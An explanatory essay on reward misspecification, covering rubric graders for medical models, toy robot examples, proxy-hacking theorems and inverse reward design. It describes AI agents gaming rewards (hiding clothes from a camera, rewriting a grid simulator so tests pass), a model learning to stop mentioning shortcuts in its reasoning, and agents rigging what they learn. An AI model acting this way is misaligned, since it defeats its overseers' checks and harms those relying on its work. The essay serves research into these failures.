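A better grader can't enforce criteria that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the stronger grader to the model it started from. Judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but the same judges preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

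About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9 per cent went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. A model can therefore raise its score by adding more. The model's answers grew longer and contained more false claims, though Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this correlation doesn't prove that the imbalance caused these changes.

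*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. Before any training, the researchers edited answers to 300 medical cases and measured the change in reward. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with several rewards. "Coverage" is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question, the kind of score that training raises. "Appropriateness" measures whether the answer makes the right decision for this user, based on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were kept out of training. A language model graded both.

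| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Single score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric, the researchers' own method, rewrites the criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns credit for a group only if it meets all of the group's criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. When the user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the weighted sum replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One of them requires that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in text. The model trained with ProRubric replied with 5,300 characters and met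 both criteria.

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so how the criteria are combined clearly matters. Changing the weights or shortening the answers had almost no effect. A single score for the whole rubric did as well as ProRubric, so a strict rule isn't the only remedy. Missing criteria also matter, since ProRubric's score fell from 36.8 to 34.5 without its failure conditions.

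Every rubric reward left the model far below its starting point on appropriateness, partly because ProRubric still adds up its groups' scores, so the model can still gain by writing more. Training the same model to imitate the example answers that came with the rubrics, with no reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and did about as well as ProRubric on HealthBench. Imitation also made the model worse at medical and science exam questions, so it isn't better overall, but developers should compare any rubric reward with it.

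### What the repairs achieved

The simplest repair is to add the missing criterion. In early experiments for the checklist paper, models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers added to every checklist an item on whether the response addressed the request directly, without irrelevant material, and gave it the maximum weight. *RubricArmor* (2026) also corrects faults in rubrics before training starts.

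*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step. A model that opens every answer with a neat summary can't rely on earning credit for being "well organised" if that criterion often doesn't count. All the answers in a group are scored on the same criteria at each step, so the comparison between them stays fair.

Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a cheap grader and checked it regularly with a stronger one. On medical questions without dropout, the model's score from the stronger grader peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the cheap grader kept rising to 72 per cent.

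| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropping 60 per cent of the medical criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, and giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers was worse still.

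Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same thing and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results when they dropped similar criteria together.

The peak scores barely differ, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would get most of the benefit without dropout. That moment is hard to find, because the stronger grader costs 20 times as much. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal. They have the model write answers while it can see the rubric, then measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. In all four of their main experiments, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the three checkers scored the model highest. The weak grader's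 reward did not show when to stop, because it kept rising almost to the end of training.

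## What happens when the components themselves are wrong?

A component is mis-specified if its score differs from the part of the true objective it stands for, as when a grader passes bad answers or a rubric leaves out conciseness. Components can be mis-specified in different ways, and the problem also affects robots, driving agents and coding agents.

### One household, five faults

Suppose a robot has three hours a day for cleaning, gardening and laundry. If it spends x₁, x₂ and x₃ hours on them, the value to its owner is

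true value = √x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃

Because of the square roots, the first hour on a job adds more value than the second, so the best plan is to spend one hour on each job, for a total value of 3. Each row below shows one change to the robot's reward and the plan that earns the most under that change.

| Fault | What is wrong with the reward | Cleaning | Gardening | Laundry | Wasted time | True value |
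|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong weight | Laundry counts half as much as it should | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 2.89 |
| Means rewarded as an end | Extra sorting of clothes earns as much as washing them | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.60 |
| Missing component | Laundry earns nothing | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.45 |
| Component applied to the wrong thing | Only the guest room's clean sheets count as laundry | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
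| Detector that can be fooled | A camera counts hidden clothes as washed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.55 |

The order of the rows depends on the numbers. For example, if laundry counted ten times as much as it should, the true value would be 2.06, which is worse than leaving laundry out.

In the last row, a camera estimates how much washing the robot has done from how few dirty clothes are on the floor. Pushing clothes under the bed clears the floor three times as fast as washing them. If the robot spends g hours hiding clothes, the camera's reading is x₃ + 3g, and the robot maximises

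√x₁ + √x₂ + √(x₃ + 3g)

An hour of hiding raises the reading as much as three hours of washing, so the robot never washes anything. It divides its time so that another minute of cleaning adds as much reward as another minute of hiding:

1 / (2√x₁) = 3 / (2√(3g)), which gives g = 3x₁

The agent therefore spends 0.6 hours each on cleaning and gardening and 1.8 hours on hiding. It earns a reward of 3.87, compared with 3 for honest work. Because the laundry score is faulty, the agent also spends 24 minutes less on each of the other two chores, whose scores were accurate. The owner would have done better with no laundry component.

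### Does the rule of combination matter?

The robot behaves differently if the designer combines the same three scores by another rule. The designer could reward the lowest of the three, or reward cleaning and gardening only if the laundry reading is at least 1.

| Rule | Cleaning | Gardening | Washing | Hiding | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.55 |
| Lowest score | 9/7 | 9/7 | 0 | 3/7 | 2.27 |
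| Laundry reading of at least 1 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2.31 |

Under the lowest-score rule, the robot hides clothes only until the laundry reading matches the other two. With the limit, it stops when the reading reaches 1. Both rules leave the robot time for cleaning and gardening, but it still does no laundry. An owner who cared only about the most neglected job would rate all three plans at 0.

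The gap between the rules widens as the robot gets better at fooling the camera:

| Speed of hiding compared with washing | Sum | Lowest score | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.55 | 2.27 | 2.31 |
| 10 times | 1.00 | 2.39 | 2.41 |
| 100 times | 0.34 | 2.44 | 2.45 |

With a sum, the robot spends more time on a trick when the trick is more effective. With the other two rules, a more effective trick lets the robot reach the required reading sooner, which leaves more time for real work. A designer who doubts a detector and expects the agent to improve therefore has a reason to put that component in a limit. Strict priority would be the worst choice, because if the laundry reading came first, the robot would hide clothes for all three hours and the true value would be 0.

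The size of the drain also depends on the square roots in the owner's value and the reward. If both used logarithms instead, the robot would spend one hour on each scored activity, no matter how easy the camera was to fool. The laundry would still go undone, but cleaning and gardening would lose nothing.

### What happens to the things nobody scored?

In the row with the missing component, laundry gets no time. Stuart Russell described the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014): when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimising system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The robot's owner never asked for zero hours of laundry, but zero leaves the most time for the jobs that earn reward.

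Even a modest goal can cause harm if its score leaves out things that matter. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the example of the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*. The broom scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Mickey Mouse, who wrote the score, would also want to subtract 10 for a flooded workshop and 1,000,000 for a death, but the score omits these penalties. Although the broom can never score more than 1, it may keep fetching water after the cauldron is almost certainly full. If it calculates a 99.9 per cent chance that the cauldron is full, more water can still raise that chance slightly, and a flood doesn't lower its score.

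*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes the pattern in two theorems. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the reward depends on only J of them (J < L). Limited resources prevent the agent from raising every attribute, and each attribute has a lowest possible level.

Their first theorem shows that if an agent keeps increasing its reward until it settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest level. If one were any higher, the agent could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the reward includes. This would earn more reward, so the state would not be final.

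The second theorem gives conditions under which the true value falls without limit. At least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough, and changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can produce the second condition, since each further gain in a scored attribute is worth less while the loss it causes in the others stays the same or grows. The household robot loses only 0.55 because it can't spend less than zero hours on laundry, but it could do more damage if it learned to cut up the clothes for cleaning rags.

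Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a content recommendation service. The service affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, which stands for users' limited attention. The reward covers only revenue and quality. With starting levels chosen for illustration, the service could go through these stages:

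| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A designer who checked the service partway would see the reward and the true value rising together. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that true value eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes they put in the reward. But the loss here is limited because no attribute can fall below 0. The second theorem's unlimited losses can occur only if attributes can fall much further.

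The theorems assume that scored and unscored attributes compete for resources. When the attributes don't compete, leaving one out of the reward can be harmless. A robot that vacuums the floor may also reduce the owner's allergies, even though nobody rewarded it for that.

### Why is a safe proxy so rare?

Skalse and colleagues' theorem about hackable rewards doesn't depend on scarce resources. In their house-cleaning example, a proxy that left out only the kitchen was safe when all three rooms were worth 1 to the owner. That holds only if the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If it can also choose at random, the same proxy is hackable:

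| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Clean only the attic, every day | 1 | 1 |

Switching to the attic alone raises the proxy by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.9. A similar pair of policies exists for almost any two rewards. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. When two rewards have different weights, a small change in those frequencies can therefore raise one and lower the other, and an agent that can randomise freely can make such changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that a pair of rewards is safe only if both rank all policies in the same order or one is constant, which gives the agent nothing to optimise. The result still holds when the agent is limited to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly free of randomness.

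The exception is when the agent has to choose from a finite list of policies, such as those that never randomise. If at least two policies on the list behave differently, there is always a safe proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues find one by gradually changing the true reward towards another reward that would reverse the order of some policies. Along the way, two policies tie before any pair has changed places, and the reward at that point is a safe proxy.

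However, the exception may not allow much simplification. A world with two states and two actions has four policies that never randomise. A simplified reward could give two of them the same value, but giving three the same value always made the reward constant. Many learning algorithms also explore by taking random actions, so the policies they use are not on the finite list.

Any component for a narrow task is a proxy for everything the designer cares about, so it will almost always be hackable in this sense. The agent may still never learn to exploit it. Skalse and colleagues point out that solving climate change would earn a dishwashing agent a low proxy reward and a high true one, but that the agent is very unlikely to do so while learning to wash dishes.

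Learning a component from data doesn't remove the problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes a learned reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is how acceptable an answer really is and s is a feature that people's recorded preferences happened to reward, such as a confident tone. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the reward follows the truth. The paper gives a case in which the reward predicts people's choices in the training data, yet optimising it lowers the share of acceptable answers. The model gains by increasing s, much as the household robot gains by hiding clothes.

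### A small reward for a stepping stone

Designers often reward useful steps towards a goal, and the boat race showed that an agent may repeat the steps and never finish. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, ask how small such a reward can be and still do serious harm. Their example has three states:

| State | True reward per step | What the agent can do |
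|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to reach the stepping stone, which works with a small probability ε |
| Stepping stone | −1 | Stay, or move on to the goal |
| Goal | M, a large number | Return to the common state |

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. Leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average, so a full round takes 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer gives the stepping stone a reward of 5, a twentieth of the reward for the goal:

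| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay on the stepping stone | −1 | 5 |

The agent stays on the stepping stone forever, which is the worst possible behaviour in this environment. Any small reward above 0.99 would have kept it there, because the agent can collect that reward on every step but the large one only about once every hundred steps.

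Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as mixing up the reward of a state with its value, meaning the future reward that an agent can expect from there:

proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

For any fixed β above 0, however small, the agent provably gets stuck on the stepping stone if M is large enough and ε small enough. With M at 100 and ε at 0.01, the stepping stone has a value 97 points above the common state, since the goal is only one step away. A β of about 2 per cent is then enough to trap the agent. The progress rewards of Ng and colleagues avoid this trap because they reward changes in how promising the agent's state is, so an agent that stays put can't keep collecting them.

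The same mistake can enter a reward learned from people's choices. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of a robot on a grid with treasure in one corner. Most people shown two short clips that both end before the robot reaches the treasure would prefer the one where it moves towards the treasure. The standard learning method assumes that people judge only the reward collected within the clip, so it gives squares near the treasure a reward of their own. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and judge them by expected future reward, the learned reward equals the value function apart from a constant.

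They cite an agent that learned the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a reward of this kind. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In a 1998 experiment, an agent steering a bicycle earned reward for getting closer to a goal and learned to circle it.

Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute at first, then for longer. A reward learned from transcripts may credit each short success. A cured patient stops coming, so the AI could earn more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. Even a reward for steps towards shutting down could give an agent a reason to stay switched on and keep taking those steps.

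In all these cases, the agent can rarely return to the real goal but can easily repeat an intermediate step. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem wherever both conditions hold, but their theorem covers only the three-state example. They acknowledge that a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

### One wrong label

A task written in temporal logic has no weights to get wrong, but a formula such as "avoid b until g" still needs a labelling function to detect b and g. A single wrong label can make the formula evaluate incorrectly.

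Suppose a robot has to cross a gridded floor to its charger without touching wet paint, and a strip of 20 painted cells lies across the direct route. On the way round, there are three steps where the robot has a 0.02 chance of slipping into paint, so it succeeds with probability 0.98³, or about 0.94. The direct route has only one such step, but the robot also has to cross the strip. Now suppose the labelling function misses one of the painted cells:

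| | Way round | Through the missed cell |
|---|---|---|
| Computed chance of success, correct labels | 0.94 | 0 |
| Computed chance of success, one cell missed | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| True chance of success | 0.94 | 0 |

The optimal policy now walks through wet paint every time. The computed chance of success rises from 0.94 to 0.98, so a designer who watched only that figure would mistake the error for an improvement. For this formula, failing to mark a cell as forbidden can never lower the best computed chance, because every run that satisfied the formula before still does, and some new runs may too.

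The labelling function is right about 19 of the 20 painted cells, but the robot heads for the one that is mislabelled. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the damage. If a detector misses each painted cell independently with a probability of 1 per cent, the chance that it misses at least one is 18 per cent for 20 cells and 63 per cent for 100. The opposite error, labelling a dry cell as painted, usually only forces a detour, though it can also close the last safe route.

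### Faults planted on purpose

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine hand-built proxies in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* and found that five led to reward hacking. They trained agents to control traffic, set pandemic restrictions, give insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes and play the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they kept a true reward that the agent never received.

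They sorted the faults into three types. A proxy could give the right components the wrong weights, use different components to measure what the designer wanted, or measure the right thing in only part of the environment:

| Type of fault | Proxies | True reward fell as agents grew more capable | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Different components | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Too narrow a scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

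Wrong weights did the least harm, as in the household example, but nine proxies are too few to rank the types with confidence. The result also depends on how the researchers increased an agent's ability. In Riverraid, larger networks performed well even when the proxy gave smooth movement too little weight, but longer training on such a proxy eventually lowered the true reward.

The traffic experiment shows how a reasonable measure can fail. The designer wanted short journeys, and the proxy rewarded a high average speed. The agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a busy highway. Smaller networks learned to merge, which briefly slowed the other cars. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp and never merged. The many cars on the highway kept moving fast, which raised the average speed, but the stopped car never got anywhere, so the average journey took longer.

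In the pandemic simulation, the proxy counted public health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions before hospitals showed signs of an outbreak. This kept both infections and average restrictions low, but it would have been unpopular because people would have seen little reason for the strict rules.

Pan and colleagues varied the size of the networks, and in some settings the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its information. More capable agents generally earned as much or more proxy reward and less true reward. In four cases the true reward dropped sharply at some network size, so tests on smaller networks would have given little warning. In most cases the proxy and true reward were strongly correlated, so a designer can't rely on correlation to catch these faults.

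Greater ability didn't always do harm. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while firing as little as possible, whereas the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks shot less but survived much longer, and they scored more points because they passed more checkpoints. (Some agents also found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it was safe and had no reason to shoot.)

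### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

These were small networks with faults that researchers had planted. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a more recent, accidental case at Google, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts during a training run also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. The penalty had a sensible purpose, but a model could reduce it either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

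The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Discussion of shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. If we treat the 26 per cent as a rise in the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126, and those the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different measures.

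In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, the amount of discussion stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the misapplied penalty caused the silence. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Developers read a model's reasoning to catch misconduct, and the mistake also made that check, which is separate from the reward, less reliable. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

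### Can designers repair the faults one by one?

Designers can usually fix a particular fault once they have found it. The owner of the household robot could put a camera under the bed, and the traffic engineers could measure journey times instead of speed. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, but argue that a very capable agent has too many other ways to fail for anyone to list in advance.

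One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages and rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both components of the reward look better, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

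An agent that acted at random would be unlikely to do such damage, because it couldn't write a change that the company would accept. Marklund and colleagues conclude that such catastrophes come from competence. Under their assumptions, they prove a lower limit on how much information a safe reward must contain about what the designer wants. Intuitively, most possible outcomes are bad, and a highly capable agent can bring about almost any of them. If only one outcome in a million were acceptable, for example, picking it out would take about 20 yes-or-no answers, and the real world has far more than a million possible outcomes.

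The theorem applies to a fixed reward that judges only outcomes and to an agent that knows its environment thoroughly, so it doesn't show that current systems are close to catastrophe. It also concerns how much information the reward contains, regardless of the source. A grader trained on huge amounts of human writing may supply much of what a designer could never write down. It is still unknown whether that is enough for a very capable agent.

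Recent experience suggests that repairs must keep pace with the models. After Claude models attacked real systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It said that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage bad behaviour. Several methods try to avoid depending on such repairs alone by building agents that allow for errors in their rewards.

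### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Even a reward with no faults doesn't determine what an agent learns to pursue. Suppose the household robot earns a reward whenever a perfect detector confirms that it has put dirty clothes in the laundry basket. In every training house, the basket is in the bathroom. The robot could learn to take clothes to the basket or to the bathroom, and both habits earn the same reward.

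In a new house where the basket is in the hall, a robot that has learned to take clothes to the bathroom, rather than to the basket, will leave them on the bathroom floor. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The robot can still find its way around and pick things up, but it uses those skills for the wrong goal. This isn't reward hacking, because leaving clothes on the bathroom floor would earn nothing. The reward didn't correct the habit during training, when taking clothes to the bathroom also took them to the basket, and it can't correct the habit after training has ended.

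Dividing the reward into parts doesn't help here. Both habits would also get the same scores for speed, breakages and energy, as long as the basket stayed in the bathroom. The robot has to train in some houses where the two habits lead to different results.

The number of such houses needed depends on the training method. Minimax regret concentrates on the situations where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from July 2025, reports that this method prevented goal misgeneralisation even when only 0.001 per cent of the training data distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. At that rate, the designer would still have to make sure that ten in every million houses were of this kind.

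## Can an agent be built to allow for errors in its components?

Designers can't find every fault in a reward before an agent does, so some researchers build agents that allow for errors in it. In one approach, the agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as a definition of it.

### The written reward as evidence

If a designer tests a household robot in a house with floorboards and rugs, the reward reflects how much the designer minds the robot driving over each. It contains no information about surfaces the house didn't have.

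Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this idea into a method called inverse reward design. The agent estimates the true reward from the written reward and the environment it was written for:

P(w* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M) × P(w*)

Here w* is a possible true reward, w̃ is the written reward, M is the training environment, and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(w*) is the probability of that true reward before the designer wrote anything. The other factor is the probability that a designer who wanted w* would write w̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

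P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M)

The number β measures the designer's skill. At β = 0, the designer is equally likely to write any reward, and at a high β, the designer almost always writes one of the best.

Suppose that going round a rug costs the robot 3 points, and the true cost of crossing it is either 1 or 5. To keep things simple, suppose the designer could write only two rewards, one that sends the robot round the rug and one that sends it across. With β = 1, the probabilities are:

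| True cost of crossing | Value of going round | Value of crossing | Chance that the designer writes "go round" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −1 | 12% |
| 5 | −3 | −5 | 88% |

If both costs were equally likely at first, a written reward that sends the robot round the rug raises the probability of the higher cost to 88 per cent. If a surface wasn't in the training house, its cost makes no difference to the robot's behaviour there, so the written reward gives no evidence about that cost and the robot stays as uncertain as it was at the start.

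The robot still has to act on that uncertainty. Suppose each step on ordinary floor costs 1 point. A short route has three such steps and one step on an unfamiliar surface, while a long route has eight ordinary steps. The surface could be wet paint, plain lino or a charging mat, with equal probability:

| Surface | Value of stepping on it | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet paint | −10 | −13 | −8 |
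| Lino | −1 | −4 | −8 |
| Charging mat | 8 | 5 | −8 |
| Average | −1 | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −10 | −13 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average takes the short route, as if it were sure the surface was lino. Ratner and colleagues planned with the average when they merged rewards written for separate environments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the worst case, so their robot takes the long route.

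A robot that plans for the worst case needs a reference point, because changing which option scores zero can change its choice. If staying put scores zero under every possible reward, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. In an early comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by using typical behaviour from the training environment as the zero point. Taking the worst case separately at each step also worked much better than taking it once for the whole route.

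### The lava test

The researchers tested the method on a grid called Lavaland. The designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, but forgets that lava might exist. Training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. Test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. They measured how often the robot touched lava.

In the first easy version, the robot had a detector for each type of terrain, including lava. It reliably avoided the lava because the training maps gave it no reason to trust the value the reward gave lava. In the second, two sensors gave matching readings for every square during training, but on the test maps one sensor identified lava as grass and the other identified it as the target. A robot that followed the written reward could head for the lava, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified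 correctly.

The harder version had no lava detector. Each square produced 50 numbers whose pattern depended on the terrain, and the written reward gave 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the researchers fitted this reward directly to the 50 numbers, using 1,000 sampled examples, the cautious robot did almost as well as in the easy version. It did worse when they first trained a classifier to sort squares into dirt, grass and target. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, and the robot had to reason from the wrong labels.

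The method can make up for a missing component only if the robot's measurements distinguish what the designer left out from other things. If lava and dirt produced the same 50 numbers, no reward based on those numbers could penalise one without the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered only rewards that are weighted sums of features. They note that if a robot recorded terrain as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of those amounts would come close to the true reward.

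The robot also needs to know a good deal about the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the method takes as given the rewards the designer could have chosen and the algorithm that turns a reward into behaviour. The formula allows for random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. Most participants in Booth and colleagues' study, for example, judged each situation separately and overlooked how rewards add up.

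A cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as the charging mat. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer about unfamiliar cases would be essential.

### Several scores for the same thing

A designer can also measure one thing in several ways, so that a single faulty detector does less harm. Amodei and colleagues suggest combining several rewards by taking their average, their minimum or a quantile, such as the second lowest of five. They add that some bad behaviour may falsely raise all the rewards together.

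The laundry camera from the earlier example shows the problem. Hiding clothes under the bed raised its reading three times as fast as washing them. Suppose the owner adds a second detector, which could be another camera that can't see under the bed or a meter that weighs the clothes going through the washing machine. The robot again has three hours, and honest work would be worth 3:

| Laundry score | True value with a second camera | True value with a meter |
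|---|---|---|
| Average of the two readings | 1.55 | 1.85 |
| Lower of the two readings | 1.55 | 3 |

The second camera changes nothing, because it has the same blind spot as the first, so both readings rise when the robot hides clothes. With the meter, the average still rewards hiding clothes more than washing them. The minimum gives no credit for hidden clothes, so the robot does an hour of each job. This assumes that the robot can't inflate the meter's reading, for instance by washing the same shirt all afternoon.

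Tests on ordinary cases can make two detectors look safer than they are. If each misses one fake in ten and their errors are independent, both miss only one in a hundred. But training pushes the agent towards the fakes that both miss. Language models used as graders may well share blind spots, since the weak and strong graders in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments made the same kinds of mistake.

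Taking the minimum can also deny the robot credit for real washing. If two detectors each independently miss real washing one time in ten, the robot gets no credit for 19 per cent of it. The median of five detectors tolerates two errors in either direction, but it fails if three share a fault.

### Learning the reward from people

If designers can't write down everything they want, an agent might learn it from them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes training a reward model on a user's feedback while an agent learns from the model's scores.

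The proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough. It also assumes that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it, so a user can train an agent to do things that the user can't do. Christiano's example of the copied picture shows that judging is sometimes harder.

Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment on Atari games that shows why the reward model and the agent should learn together. Researchers took a fully trained reward model, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on its scores. Those scores kept rising while the agent's real game score collapsed. With continuing feedback, a user can notice when the agent exploits the reward model and correct the model. Leike and colleagues still describe this kind of reward hacking as possibly the greatest weakness of their approach.

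When a result is too long or technical for a person to judge alone, Leike and colleagues suggest dividing the judgement into parts and training simpler agents to help with each. To judge a novel, one assistant could summarise the plot while others check the grammar and follow the characters. The parts have to cover the whole judgement, because the agent being judged may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. One agent could propose the division and another could look for omissions. It isn't known whether small errors by the assistants would grow from one generation of agents to the next.

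A learned reward can be readable. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, use a language model to search for a reward, written as computer code, that explains an expert's behaviour. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, learn a reward for language models from a small set of features that separate expert answers from the model's own. People can inspect these rewards, which improved the models' answers. But a reward learned this way can't account for conciseness, for example, unless someone includes a feature for it.

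### An agent that chooses its teacher

Continuing feedback creates a further problem, because an agent may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Being a banker earns a reward of 10 and being a doctor earns 1, and the child adopts whichever goal the first parent names. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask.

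Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's actions can change the reward it expects to learn, averaged over possible outcomes. They call it "uninfluenceable" if the learned reward depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change.

A process that is impossible to rig in this sense can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent should want white or black to win a chess game, and the agent plays that side. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals without swapping sides. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent will make the swap, because it then only has to lose on purpose, which is easier than winning.

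Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a small grid. The father is one square away from the agent and the mother two, and each turn lowers the agent's reward by 0.1. They defined the correct goal as whatever the mother would say. A standard agent is undecided until it asks a parent, then adopts the first answer it hears. A "counterfactual" agent uses the answer the mother would have given if the agent had followed a fixed plan of going straight to her.

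| What the agent knows beforehand | Standard agent | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is equally likely, independently | Asks the father because he is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
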